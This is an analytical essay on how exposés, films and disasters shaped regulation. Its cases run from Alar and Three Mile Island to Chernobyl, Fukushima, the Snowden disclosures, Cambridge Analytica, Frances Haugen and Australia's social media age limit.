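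In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, and its allies were still asking Congress to make any extension of the EPA's review deadlines depend on progress with organophosphates and other dangerous pesticides. Litigation did much to end DDT, but it has produced contradictory orders on chlorpyrifos. According to the Center's *Trump EPA Approves Two More ‘Forever Chemical’ Pesticides* (2026), the Supreme Court in June 2026 limited the ability of people who believe a pesticide has injured them to sue manufacturers.

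### Did Carson cause malaria deaths?

DDT kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and some critics say Carson provoked a ban that led to millions of deaths. Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked for a pesticide company, argued in 1971 that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT and ruin the campaign against malaria. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says the ban killed more people than Hitler. Free-market think tanks spread this accusation widely in 2007, the centennial of Carson's birth.

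The ban did not stop anyone from using DDT against malaria, because Ruckelshaus exempted public health uses and exports. American exports fell by half, from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, but that was before the ban took effect. According to the Environment & Society Portal, mosquitoes were by then becoming resistant because farmers had used so much DDT, and the World Health Organization reluctantly stopped using it as a result. If so, using less DDT on crops in malarial countries, as Carson's argument implied, would have helped keep it effective.

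Jukes's argument about prejudice is harder to dismiss, because a chemical can lose support abroad while remaining legal to export. But the claim that the book caused millions of deaths lacks the evidence it needs. A critic would have to identify places where DDT still worked, show that health officials or donors gave it up there because of the American controversy, and allow for any methods that replaced it when counting the victims.

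### Alar

Daminozide, sold as Alar, kept apples on the tree longer and improved their appearance. It breaks down into UDMH, a chemical that caused tumors in laboratory animals. The EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) records that the agency opened a special review of Alar in July 1984. Outside scientists criticized the early studies, and the EPA asked for more research instead of banning Alar. Many growers and food companies stopped using it anyway, and by 1987 sales had fallen 75 percent.

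On February 1, 1989, the EPA announced that it had started proceedings to take Alar off the market. On February 26, the CBS program *60 Minutes* broadcast a report, based on an NRDC study, that called Alar the most potent cancer-causing agent in the food supply. An EPA administrator admitted on the program that the agency had known of a cancer risk for 16 years. NRDC's *All About Alar* says apple purchases fell by as much as 60 percent by some estimates, and growers reported losses of $100 million.

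The EPA moved only slightly faster than before. In May, after an investigation prompted by the uproar, it raised its estimate of the share of the apple crop treated with Alar to 15 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*. The EPA refused to suspend Alar immediately and said a ban would take at least 18 months. Ninety-six days after the broadcast, on June 2, the manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar in the United States. Its vice president said the company had not changed its opinion about Alar's safety, the Los Angeles Times' *Uniroyal Ends U.S. Sale of Alar; Apple Growers Elated* reported. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) shows that one of the three cancer studies the agency had ordered was still unfinished when it announced in November that it would cancel all food uses at Uniroyal's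 request.

The EPA had begun proceedings on Alar before the broadcast, so the chemical would probably have disappeared from American apples eventually. The broadcast mainly sped up its removal. Uniroyal withdrew Alar almost a year and a half earlier than the EPA's own minimum of 18 months would have allowed, and the difference was larger if the agency would have moved more slowly without the uproar.

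DDT's makers never faced the commercial pressure that Alar's maker did. Shoppers who feared Alar could refuse to buy apples, and because they couldn't tell which apples had been treated, growers who had never used it lost money too. The whole apple industry therefore had a reason to want Alar off the market. In DDT's last years, farmers used it mainly on cotton, which gave shoppers no such leverage.

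#### How dangerous was it?

The broadcast reported the NRDC's estimate that about one in 4,000 preschool children would eventually develop cancer from eight pesticides, including Alar. It put this risk at about 250 times the level the EPA considered acceptable, which implies an acceptable risk of one in a million. The EPA estimated that the risk from UDMH to the whole population was 50 times the acceptable level, or about one in 20,000. The two estimates cover different chemicals and populations, so they are less inconsistent than they seem.

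ABC7 New York's *Chemicals coat apples decades after Alar scare* reports that later EPA studies found Alar to be a carcinogen, but only one-twentieth as potent as the NRDC report had estimated. If Alar had accounted for the entire NRDC figure, dividing by 20 would give a risk of one in 80,000, which is still about 12 times the acceptable level but little reason to throw away apples. Years later, two scientists who had reviewed the NRDC report still disagreed about how it communicated the risk, with one calling it alarmist and the other finding it reasonable. The American Council on Science and Health, which often defends pesticides, presents the episode as a needless scare in ACSH (2009). Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade fits the panic over apples better than it fits the EPA's decision, which rested on animal studies the agency had been collecting for years.

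Eleven growers in Washington State, representing about 4,700, sued CBS in 1990 for disparaging their apples. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they had not produced evidence that any particular statement was false. The growers had argued that nobody had tested Alar's effects on people, but the court accepted animal tests as a legitimate basis for judging cancer risk. It also refused to consider whether the program's overall message was misleading, so the ruling does not settle whether the broadcast exaggerated. After the scare, farm and pesticide lobbyists persuaded eleven states to pass laws allowing damages for disparaging perishable food. One lasting result of the broadcast was therefore greater legal risk for similar broadcasts.

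The broadcast's link to the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 is weaker. That law requires the EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless reliable data support a different one. The NRDC report had emphasized that children eat more apple products for their weight than adults do, and one of its campaigners, Wendy Gordon, later said its breakthrough was in improving pesticide standards for young children. The law addresses the report's concern about children, but it passed seven years after the broadcast, and Gordon had an interest in claiming success. A draft or committee record that traced the children's provision to the Alar dispute would be stronger evidence. The provision has had practical effects, as in 2020, when the EPA kept the full tenfold margin in assessing the risks of chlorpyrifos.

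## Nuclear power: The China Syndrome, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors by the time *The China Syndrome* reached theaters, much as American farmers were already giving up DDT when *Silent Spring* came out. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), utilities ordered 39 reactors in 1972 and a record 44 in 1973, but only 11 from 1975 through 1978. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of the 191 projects then planned or under construction and canceled nine. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the Three Mile Island accident, reports two orders in 1978.

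The oil embargo of 1973 hurt the utilities that would have bought nuclear reactors, though it had seemed likely to help nuclear power. Their fuel bills rose, inflation made borrowing expensive, and a recession reduced demand. Nuclear projects suffered most because they cost more to build than coal plants. Koomey shows in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* that annual growth in electricity use slowed from about 7 percent before the early 1970s to about 3 percent afterward. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, so few needed another plant.

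Construction was also getting slower and more expensive. *Time* reports that the cost of a reactor had more than doubled, and that the average building time had grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This suggests that local opposition contributed to the cost of reactors, so cost and protest are not fully separate explanations.

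Opposition was well organized by then. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined the campaign in 1972, and by one estimate print coverage of nuclear issues grew by 400 percent over the next four years. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at the site of two planned reactors in Seabrook, New Hampshire. But opponents usually lost when the public voted. Seven states rejected limits on nuclear power in 1976, though Montana, which had no nuclear plants, approved them in 1978.

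By then, Congress had also made the largest change to the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A 1974 law split it up and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Opinion before and after March 1979

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 theaters, and within two weeks Columbia Pictures reported that none of its films had ever earned more outside a holiday period. Because the accident followed after only twelve days, the main polls compare a date before both events with a date after both. Walker reports these results:

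| Poll | Share in favor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*–CBS | Building more nuclear plants | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) |
| *New York Times*–CBS | Building one in your community | 55% (July 1977) | 38% (April 1979) |
| Harris | Building more nuclear plants | 57% (October 1978) | 52% (April 1979) |

The first row shows a fall of 23 points over 21 months, and the last row shows a fall of 5 points over six months. One possible reason for the difference is that the pollsters worded their questions differently. Another is that much of the decline came before October 1978, too early for the film or the accident to have caused it.

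In a Gallup poll taken the week after the accident, 63 percent of Americans still thought it at least somewhat important to build more nuclear plants, and 65 percent opposed closing all the existing ones.

### Stricter rules for running reactors

The accident began with a minor malfunction, after which a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control room had no clear indicator of the valve's position or of the water level around the core, and the operators misread what they saw until the core was partly uncovered. About half of it melted, but very little of the most dangerous radioactive material escaped. Engineers learned of the melting only in the mid-1980s, so the reforms of 1979 and 1980 responded to an accident that seemed less severe than it was.

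President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, the commission blamed "people-related" problems more than equipment and made 44 recommendations, including better operator training and clearer instruments. The White House endorsed 38 of them outright. A proposed moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission.

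The link between the accident and the new rules is unusually well documented. An NRC task force called for instruments showing the coolant level and the position of the valve that had stuck. Because communication had broken down during the crisis, the agency installed direct telephone lines to every plant. It also set up an office to collect lessons from operating reactors. In August 1980 it ruled that no new plant could operate without a satisfactory emergency plan. Planning would cover direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and contaminated food within about fifty. The NRC also stationed inspectors at more plants after the accident, but it had begun that program in 1977.

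A 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows what might have happened without a crisis. It began much like the accident at Three Mile Island, but an operator closed a second valve in time. The manufacturer of both reactors and the NRC knew about the incident, but neither effectively warned other plants. Technical information alone had not been enough to change practice. We can't tell from this comparison whether the damage or the publicity made the difference in 1979, because Davis-Besse had little of either.

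Publicity probably mattered most for emergency planning, where angry members of Congress pressed the NRC to act. It also gave the industry a reason to police itself. Like apple growers during the Alar scare, utilities realized that trouble at one company could ruin all of them. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants and pressures the executives of poor performers. They also hoped it would keep the NRC out of their management. When operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were found sleeping on duty in 1987, the NRC shut the reactor and the institute successfully pressed the company's board to replace its top executives.

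The film contributed much less to these rules, judging by their content. Its villains falsified construction records, but the reforms concentrated on training, instruments, management and evacuation. One scene does fit the reforms, because a stuck gauge misleads the operators about the water level, but the investigators had a real control room to study and didn't need the film to suggest the problem.

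Plants ran better afterward. They typically produced 50 to 60 percent of their maximum output in the 1970s and about 70 percent a decade later, while emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents worldwide, finds fewer moderately costly events after Three Mile Island but no reduction in the risk of extreme ones.

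### The end of new orders

Annual reactor orders in the United States had already fallen from 44 to two before the accident, which popular accounts also blame for the end of reactor construction there. At most, the accident explains why orders then fell to zero and did not recover.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The remaining 60 percent came later, but other pressures worsened at the same time. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, and utilities had too much capacity until at least 1984. A 1978 law also opened the electricity market to independent producers. Unlike utilities, investors in competitive markets could not count on customers to pay for cost overruns. Koomey concludes that such factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

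The accident had a stronger effect on plants already under construction. The NRC suspended licensing for a time, and its new requirements raised costs. Construction took longest for reactors begun in 1973 and 1974. Expensive changes to half-finished plants could explain this, though slower growth in demand also gave utilities a reason to delay them. According to Walker, utilities canceled 28 plants between the accident and early 1985, some of them nearly complete.

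Comparing countries helps separate these causes. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. French viewers saw the news from Pennsylvania too, but France kept building and had 43 reactors by 1985. It had little oil or gas, and its state-owned utility was committed to nuclear power. In the United States, new orders would probably have stayed close to zero in the early 1980s even without the accident. It is harder to say whether they would have revived after interest rates fell.

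### Chernobyl and the interests of fossil fuel producers

On April 26, 1986, explosions destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Thirty-one plant employees and emergency workers soon died, the authorities permanently resettled about 130,000 people, and fallout spread across Europe. In an American poll that May, 78 percent opposed building more nuclear plants, though a majority opposed closing existing ones. In Finland, favorable opinions of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent.

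Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary study, try to measure the effect on construction and explain it. They use records from the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and estimate, in simplified form,

annual growth in operating reactors = β × (after Chernobyl) + country's own average + controls

Here β is the change in the number of reactors that a typical country added each year. The estimates range from −0.30 to −0.68 for all countries together, depending on the controls. They range from −0.70 to −1.19 for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and from about zero to −0.30 for the other 19.

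This result may overstate Chernobyl's effect because it is based on counts of operating reactors. If a reactor took twelve years to build, one ordered in the record year of 1973 would have opened in 1985. American openings would therefore have dropped in the late 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident, and the United States had 90 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. The equation also can't separate Chernobyl's effect from those of other worldwide changes at about that time, including the collapse of oil prices in early 1986. A study of orders or construction starts would be a better test.

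The researchers attribute the slowdown to fossil fuel producers, who they argue used public fear to fight a competitor. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. In the newer study, the researchers look for evidence within two countries.

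For the United States, the paper matches campaign donations with 37,203 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members did not vote for nuclear power less often when they received more money from fossil fuel companies. Afterward they did, mainly on closely contested bills. The companies' donations also rose by an estimated 40.5 percent relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, but that cycle began more than a year before the accident. The estimate is only weakly significant, and it comes from taking the logarithm of each donation plus one, which gives unreliable percentages when most firms donate nothing, as happened here.

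Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it. Those with twice the share of such advertising published roughly 17 percent more of these articles (2^0.224 ≈ 1.17). Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertisements, so if they influenced the coverage, they did so through editors' concern for existing advertisers.

The British evidence is clearer about motives. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, the number of anti-nuclear speeches these members gave rose by 0.128 a month relative to other members, a large increase given an average of 0.021. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change. But the increase began only in 1987, and 43 percent of all anti-nuclear speeches mentioned coal, while just 10 percent mentioned Chernobyl. The miners had lost a strike in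 1985 and their pits were closing, so their representatives had reason to attack nuclear power even without the accident.

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution from fossil fuels, but they warn readers not to take this figure literally. They assume that 389 reactors would otherwise have opened and multiply that number by the air-quality benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have several reactors.

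The evidence that Chernobyl tightened safety rules is stronger than the evidence that it stopped construction. GZERO Media (2026) reports that countries agreed on stricter standards and installed faster shutdown systems, while world nuclear capacity kept growing, though more slowly. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the disaster as one factor among several.

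The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing Nuclear Energy?* recounts that Ukraine's protests against nuclear power were enormous in 1989, partly because they were also protests against Soviet rule. After independence, the country needed the electricity and came to rely on reactors for more than half its supply. The Kennan Institute observes that, paradoxically, nations closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory.

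### Four responses to Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and television audiences around the world watched its reactor buildings explode. Governments then made very different decisions about nuclear power, although they had seen the same footage.

Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already enacted a phase-out in 2002, but Angela Merkel's center-right government had extended the reactors' lives a few months before the accident. Baden-Württemberg held an important state election sixteen days after the tsunami. *Green governments* (2020) studies what happened there when a Green-led coalition replaced the center-right. Merkel's party therefore had a recent, unpopular decision to reverse, a strong antinuclear competitor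 and an existing phase-out plan, which is close to what Kingdon meant by an open policy window.

Britain's coalition government also included a party opposed to nuclear power, the Liberal Democrats, but they had agreed in 2010 not to block new plants, and both larger parties supported building them. The government asked its chief nuclear inspector to review the accident, and he found no reason to curtail the British program. Parliament approved a list of sites for new reactors four months after the tsunami.

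France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, so closing them as Germany did would have been far more disruptive. Coalition politics still had some effect. The Socialists made an electoral pact with the Greens, won in 2012, and passed a law in 2015 to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half by 2025. France closed only two reactors as a result, and parliament abolished the target in 2023.

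Japan suffered the accident itself, so it was reacting to more than images. It created a new regulator, and for almost two years from September 2013 no reactor operated. Yet Japan never passed a phase-out law. The government that wanted to end nuclear power by the 2030s lost the December 2012 election to the Liberal Democratic Party, which had built up the industry and worried about the cost of imported fuel. Reactors reopened slowly because each had to meet stricter standards and needed local consent, and some also faced lawsuits.

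The accident seems to have strengthened policies for which parties had already prepared the ground.

Comparing American polls taken years apart can mislead about Fukushima's effect on public opinion. Makarin and colleagues cite a fall in support for nuclear energy in Gallup polls, from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, as a sign of the accident's influence. But Gallup found 57 percent support in early March 2011, just before the accident, and 57 percent again a year later. Most of the decline came after that, when cheap gas had made nuclear power seem less necessary.

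### Did HBO's *Chernobyl* change anything?

HBO's five-part drama *Chernobyl* reached a large international audience in May and June 2019, when no new nuclear accident was also influencing opinion. Gallup found that 49 percent of Americans supported nuclear energy that March and 51 percent did in 2022. This is evidence against a large, lasting fall in support, but the polls are too far apart to rule out a brief one, and the pandemic and an energy crisis came between them. A better test would have surveyed the same people just before and after the broadcast, as researchers did for *The Day After*.

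Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, which had returned to service in 1985, closed on September 20, 2019, a few months after the series' final episode. The timing is not evidence that the series contributed to the closure, because the owner had announced in 2017 that it would close the reactor in September 2019 unless the state gave it financial help. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons American reactors were closing.

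### The return to nuclear power

By 2026, some countries that had turned against nuclear power had closed their last reactors, while others had dropped their policies against it. Germany completed its phase-out in April 2023, after an energy crisis had delayed the last closures by less than four months. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. That August, most people who voted in a referendum favored restarting it, but too few took part for the result to be binding. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, 22 years after adopting it. That year, Japan's government also dropped its stated aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible.

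In the United States, Gallup measured support for nuclear energy at 61 percent in 2025, close to the 2010 record. That May, President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up nuclear construction, including one that told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A few weeks later, he fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering warns that such interference threatens the agency's independence and could turn the public against nuclear energy again. If she is right, the reform most at risk is the separation of promotion from regulation, which Congress enacted before *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island. The industry's own inspection body, by contrast, still operates.

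Unit 1 at Three Mile Island may also reopen. Its owner, Constellation, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would buy the electricity for its data centers, and as of late 2025 the company aimed to restart the reactor in 2027. The plant's history and reputation had changed little between 2019, when the unit closed, and 2024. The obvious difference was that a customer now wanted a large, steady supply of low-carbon power and would pay for it.

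That comparison suggests that policy changed mainly because demand rose, and other evidence supports this. Ukraine went back to nuclear power when it needed electricity, although few places had more reason to fear it. Belgium began to reverse its phase-out after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) links the latest push to another war that threatened energy supplies. American support was lowest five years after Fukushima, when gas was cheap, although fear should have been strongest right after the accident.

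Fear of nuclear power still limits the effect of demand for electricity. Japan badly needed electricity in 2013 but left its reactors idle, and Germany closed its last three soon after the worst energy shortage in decades. In both countries, the Fukushima accident had led to rules or laws that stayed in force when energy became expensive. Demand may also reduce fear directly, because people worried about their electricity bills have a reason to view reactors more favorably. Polls alone therefore can't show which changed first.

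## Social media and personal data: from Snowden to The Anxious Generation

Governments saw the same footage from Fukushima and made different decisions about nuclear power. Revelations about the internet allow a similar comparison. Each reached Europeans, Americans and Australians at about the same time, but their legislatures were at different stages of writing rules.

### Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the agency and its British counterpart monitored phone and internet use around the world. One program, PRISM, collected data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

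The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, before Snowden's disclosures, so they can't have inspired it. The proposal already required companies to obtain explicit consent before collecting personal data, and let regulators fine them up to 2 percent of their global income. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) makes the narrower claim that the disclosures stopped the European Parliament from weakening the proposal.

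Records from just before the disclosures support him. By May 2013 the parliamentary committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments and postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member responsible for the bill, said more than 80 percent of the amendments suggested by outsiders came from companies. On May 29 he complained that Parliament was only going "to water down existing law." On June 6, the day before the PRISM story appeared in Europe, the justice commissioner was still defending the protections of a 1995 directive as her "absolute red line."

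Parliament's position then hardened quickly. Conservative members who had sympathized with the companies called for a clause against NSA surveillance. That autumn the committee approved a strengthened text with one vote against. Albrecht said members had accepted his amendments in two hours, to everyone's surprise. The full Parliament passed the text in March 2014 with 621 votes in favor.

Rossi uses Culpepper's theory of quiet politics to argue that companies lost influence because the public had started to care. He found that the number of articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries tripled. This measure is partly circular, because his search terms would catch almost any story about Snowden, even one unrelated to the rules for companies, so the dated statements by officials are better evidence.

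The committee had not voted before June 2013, so nobody knows how many of the 3,000 amendments would have survived. Rossi's account also covers only the Parliament, while national governments had an equal say and took until 2016 to agree. Germany had been one of the GDPR's strongest opponents. Chancellor Merkel later criticized Britain for delaying the law, but in December 2013 an anonymous source told *Der Spiegel* that Germany was still delaying it too.

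The GDPR also only partly addresses what Snowden exposed. He revealed government spying, while the GDPR mainly governs companies and does not cover national security. The head of a technology trade association made this objection at the time. Privacy advocates answered that the spies were taking data the companies had gathered. The final regulation does restrict the transfer of data to foreign courts and authorities, but the idea predated Snowden's disclosures. The Commission had put a similar clause in an early draft and dropped it before publishing the proposal in 2012.

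Other researchers disagree about how much credit Snowden deserves. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, credits consumer advocates with turning the lobbying around and calls Snowden their unexpected ally. *Explaining the Emergence of European Data Protection Norms* gives more weight to EU institutions, which promoted data protection for years, often against the wishes of member states. The two explanations are compatible, because the institutions produced a draft and had officials ready to defend it, and the disclosures weakened its opponents at a critical time. Without Snowden, Europe would probably still have passed a data protection regulation, but a weaker one.

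The disclosures also affected Safe Harbour, an agreement that let American companies bring Europeans' data to the United States. Eurozine's *On data protection* recounts that European regulators criticized the agreement in 2002 and 2004 without result. In November 2013 an official report called for a review and cited the leaks as a reason. The European Court of Justice struck down the agreement in October 2015, a decision the political scientist Sidney Tarrow counts among the effects of Snowden's revelations. Regulators had made the same complaints for a decade, so the different outcome after the leaks is good evidence that the leaks mattered.

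#### American surveillance law

In the United States, the documents mattered partly because people could use them in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency had monitored them. One of Snowden's first documents was a secret order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection of call records.

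The legal provision behind the program was due to expire on June 1. The next day, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the government to use specific search terms to request them. The NSA ended this reduced program in 2019, and the provision lapsed in 2020.

But Congress renewed the legal authority behind PRISM in 2018, and again in April 2024 for two years. The 2024 law also widened the range of businesses that must cooperate. Both programs became notorious at the same time, but publicity ended only the one that officials could most easily do without. A government oversight board had found the call records almost useless against terrorism and PRISM valuable.

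### Cambridge Analytica

*The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook users for a presidential campaign, but little happened. The story became a scandal in March 2018, when a whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, came forward. By then, Cambridge Analytica had also worked for Donald Trump's winning campaign, and Facebook was already being criticized over Russian propaganda. The misuse of data was the same in both years, so the basic facts alone were not enough to cause a scandal.

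The Cambridge Analytica scandal can't have caused the passage of the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016. People often connect the two because the regulation took effect in May 2018, two months after the scandal broke. At most, the scandal made companies and the public take the new rules more seriously.

California's privacy law has a better claim to be a result of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, began preparing a ballot initiative on data privacy in 2017. Facebook gave $200,000 to the campaign against it, then withdrew its support in April 2018, after the scandal broke. Mactaggart collected more than 600,000 signatures, enough to put the measure before voters in November. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28. Legislators passed one unanimously that day, about a week after unveiling it. Companies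 disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative, which would have been much harder to amend later.

Legislators mentioned Cambridge Analytica in the law's findings and concluded that people's desire for privacy had grown as a result. This is weak evidence of their motives, because the initiative forced them to act and predated the scandal. But the scandal probably improved Mactaggart's bargaining position, since he might have faced much better funded opposition if Facebook had kept opposing the initiative.

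The size of the penalties also reflected regulators' existing powers more than the scale of the outrage. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first privacy offense, but it accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order that forbade the company to mislead users about their privacy. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook only £500,000 over the same affair, because that was the maximum under the law in force at the time.

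Congress questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, for two days in April 2018 but passed no general privacy law. A House committee approved a privacy bill 53 to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. A new draft failed in 2024. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue. The first dispute arose partly because California had succeeded in passing a strong law of its own. The experiment in which an article about Cambridge Analytica raised support for regulation suggests that public opinion was not the main obstacle.

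### The Social Dilemma

The Social Dilemma, a film Netflix released in September 2020, argues that social media companies make money by keeping people hooked, and that this harms mental health and democracy. In a collection of reviews by media scholars, also titled *The Social Dilemma*, Preston, Mansell and colleagues (2020) put the film's audience at about 100 million people in 190 countries. The figure of 38 million on the film's website covers only the first four weeks, and Netflix at that time counted any account that had played a title for two minutes.

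The director made the film with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit founded by former technology employees, so an organization was ready to use the attention, as local activists had been with *Gasland*. Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder and the film's most prominent speaker, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2021. But he had also testified in June 2019, more than a year before Netflix released the film, so he could evidently get a hearing without it.

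No law clearly traces back to the film. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act three months after the release, but it had promised the law in 2019 and was already consulting on it in the summer of 2020. The act makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The British government had also set out its plans for online safety before the film came out, in April 2019.

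Any influence the film had is hard to find, because it says platforms should not regulate themselves but gives legislators no specific rule to adopt. The reviewer Eugenia Siapera thought it exaggerated the platforms' power and offered no credible long-term solutions. Robin Mansell objected that it presented the problem mainly as unethical design choices. The film may still have prepared its audience to believe later accusations against Facebook.

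### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing a series based on them in September 2021. In the best-known document, about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Outside researchers had long argued about such harms, but Haugen's documents showed what the company itself had found.

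The EU and Britain already had bills that Haugen could influence. She testified to the European Parliament in November 2021, while it was amending the Digital Services Act. The final law, adopted in 2022, requires large platforms to assess the risk of serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, a phrase missing from the Commission's 2020 list of risks. The change fits her evidence, though many campaigners wanted similar wording. The main duties to assess risks and give researchers access to data were already in the 2020 proposal, before she went public.

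In Britain, Haugen testified in October 2021 to the committee examining a draft Online Safety Bill, which the government had published in May. The bill became law in 2023 and requires platforms to protect children from harmful content. British politicians also had a domestic reason to act. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed large amounts of material about self-harm, died in 2017. Her father began campaigning publicly in 2019, and in 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death. Haugen strengthened the case for the law, but it probably would have passed without her.

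In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn led the hearing at which Haugen testified, and four months later they introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. This is one of the closest links between a revelation and a bill. The act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders, worried about free speech, did not bring it to a vote before that Congress ended. The senators reintroduced it in 2025.

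State laws and lawsuits went further. California passed a children's design code in 2022, which a federal judge blocked the next year. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram soon after Haugen's disclosures and sued its owner, Meta, in 2023. *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle* (Flew, 2026) reports that courts in Los Angeles and New Mexico have since made findings against Meta and Google over addictive design. Internal documents are especially useful in such cases because plaintiffs often have to prove what a company knew.

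### How The Anxious Generation reached Australian law

*The Anxious Generation* came out in March 2024, and Annabel Malinauskas, the wife of South Australia's premier, read it soon afterward. Her husband, Peter, told CBS News that she put the finished book on her lap and said, "You better do something about this!" (*Australia's new social media ban for kids started with a mom*). He told much the same story, with an added expletive, in October 2024 (South Western Times, *SA Premier Peter Malinauskas says wife Annabel pushed him*). The federal law had not yet passed, so he did not invent the story to explain the law's success, though the story did give his policy an appealing origin.

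Kaye (2024), a Reuters journalist, reconstructs what happened next:

- In May, Malinauskas asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia's High Court, whether a state could set an age limit for social media.
- In September, French delivered a 276-page report with a model law, and Malinauskas proposed a ban for children under 14.
- The next day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national law by the end of the year.
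- In late November, the federal parliament banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms.

The links between these steps are unusually well documented. The Premier of South Australia's *Premier welcomes national support for social media ban for children* records that Albanese said French's work would inform the national law. After the law passed, the Premier's *Federal Parliament passes social media ban for children under 16* described the bill as modeled on French's draft. The state government had an interest in taking credit, but French himself told Kaye that the law included some of his main recommendations, such as a national rule that makes platforms responsible for keeping children out.

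Other parts of the law came from elsewhere. South Australia's plan would have let 14- and 15-year-olds use social media with a parent's permission, but the federal law set the limit at 16 and gave parents no say. Haidt's book recommends 16, but several Australian campaigns also called for it. The radio host Michael Wipfli led one called 36 Months, named after the three years between the usual minimum age of 13 and 16. Peter Dutton, the leader of the federal opposition, promised in June to set the limit at 16 within 100 days of taking office.

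#### Other pressures in 2024

Australian politicians had several reasons to confront social media companies that year. In March, Meta announced that it would stop paying news publishers for their content, which helped prompt a parliamentary inquiry into social media. In April, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, began a legal fight with X over false and graphic posts about two knife attacks in Sydney. In May, News Corp, the largest newspaper publisher in Australia, started a campaign called Let Them Be Kids to ban under-16s from social media. Its papers published accounts by parents whose children had harmed or killed themselves after bullying or distress over body image. News Corp also had a commercial grievance against Meta, one of the campaign's main targets, because it stood to lose money from Meta's decision to stop paying publishers.

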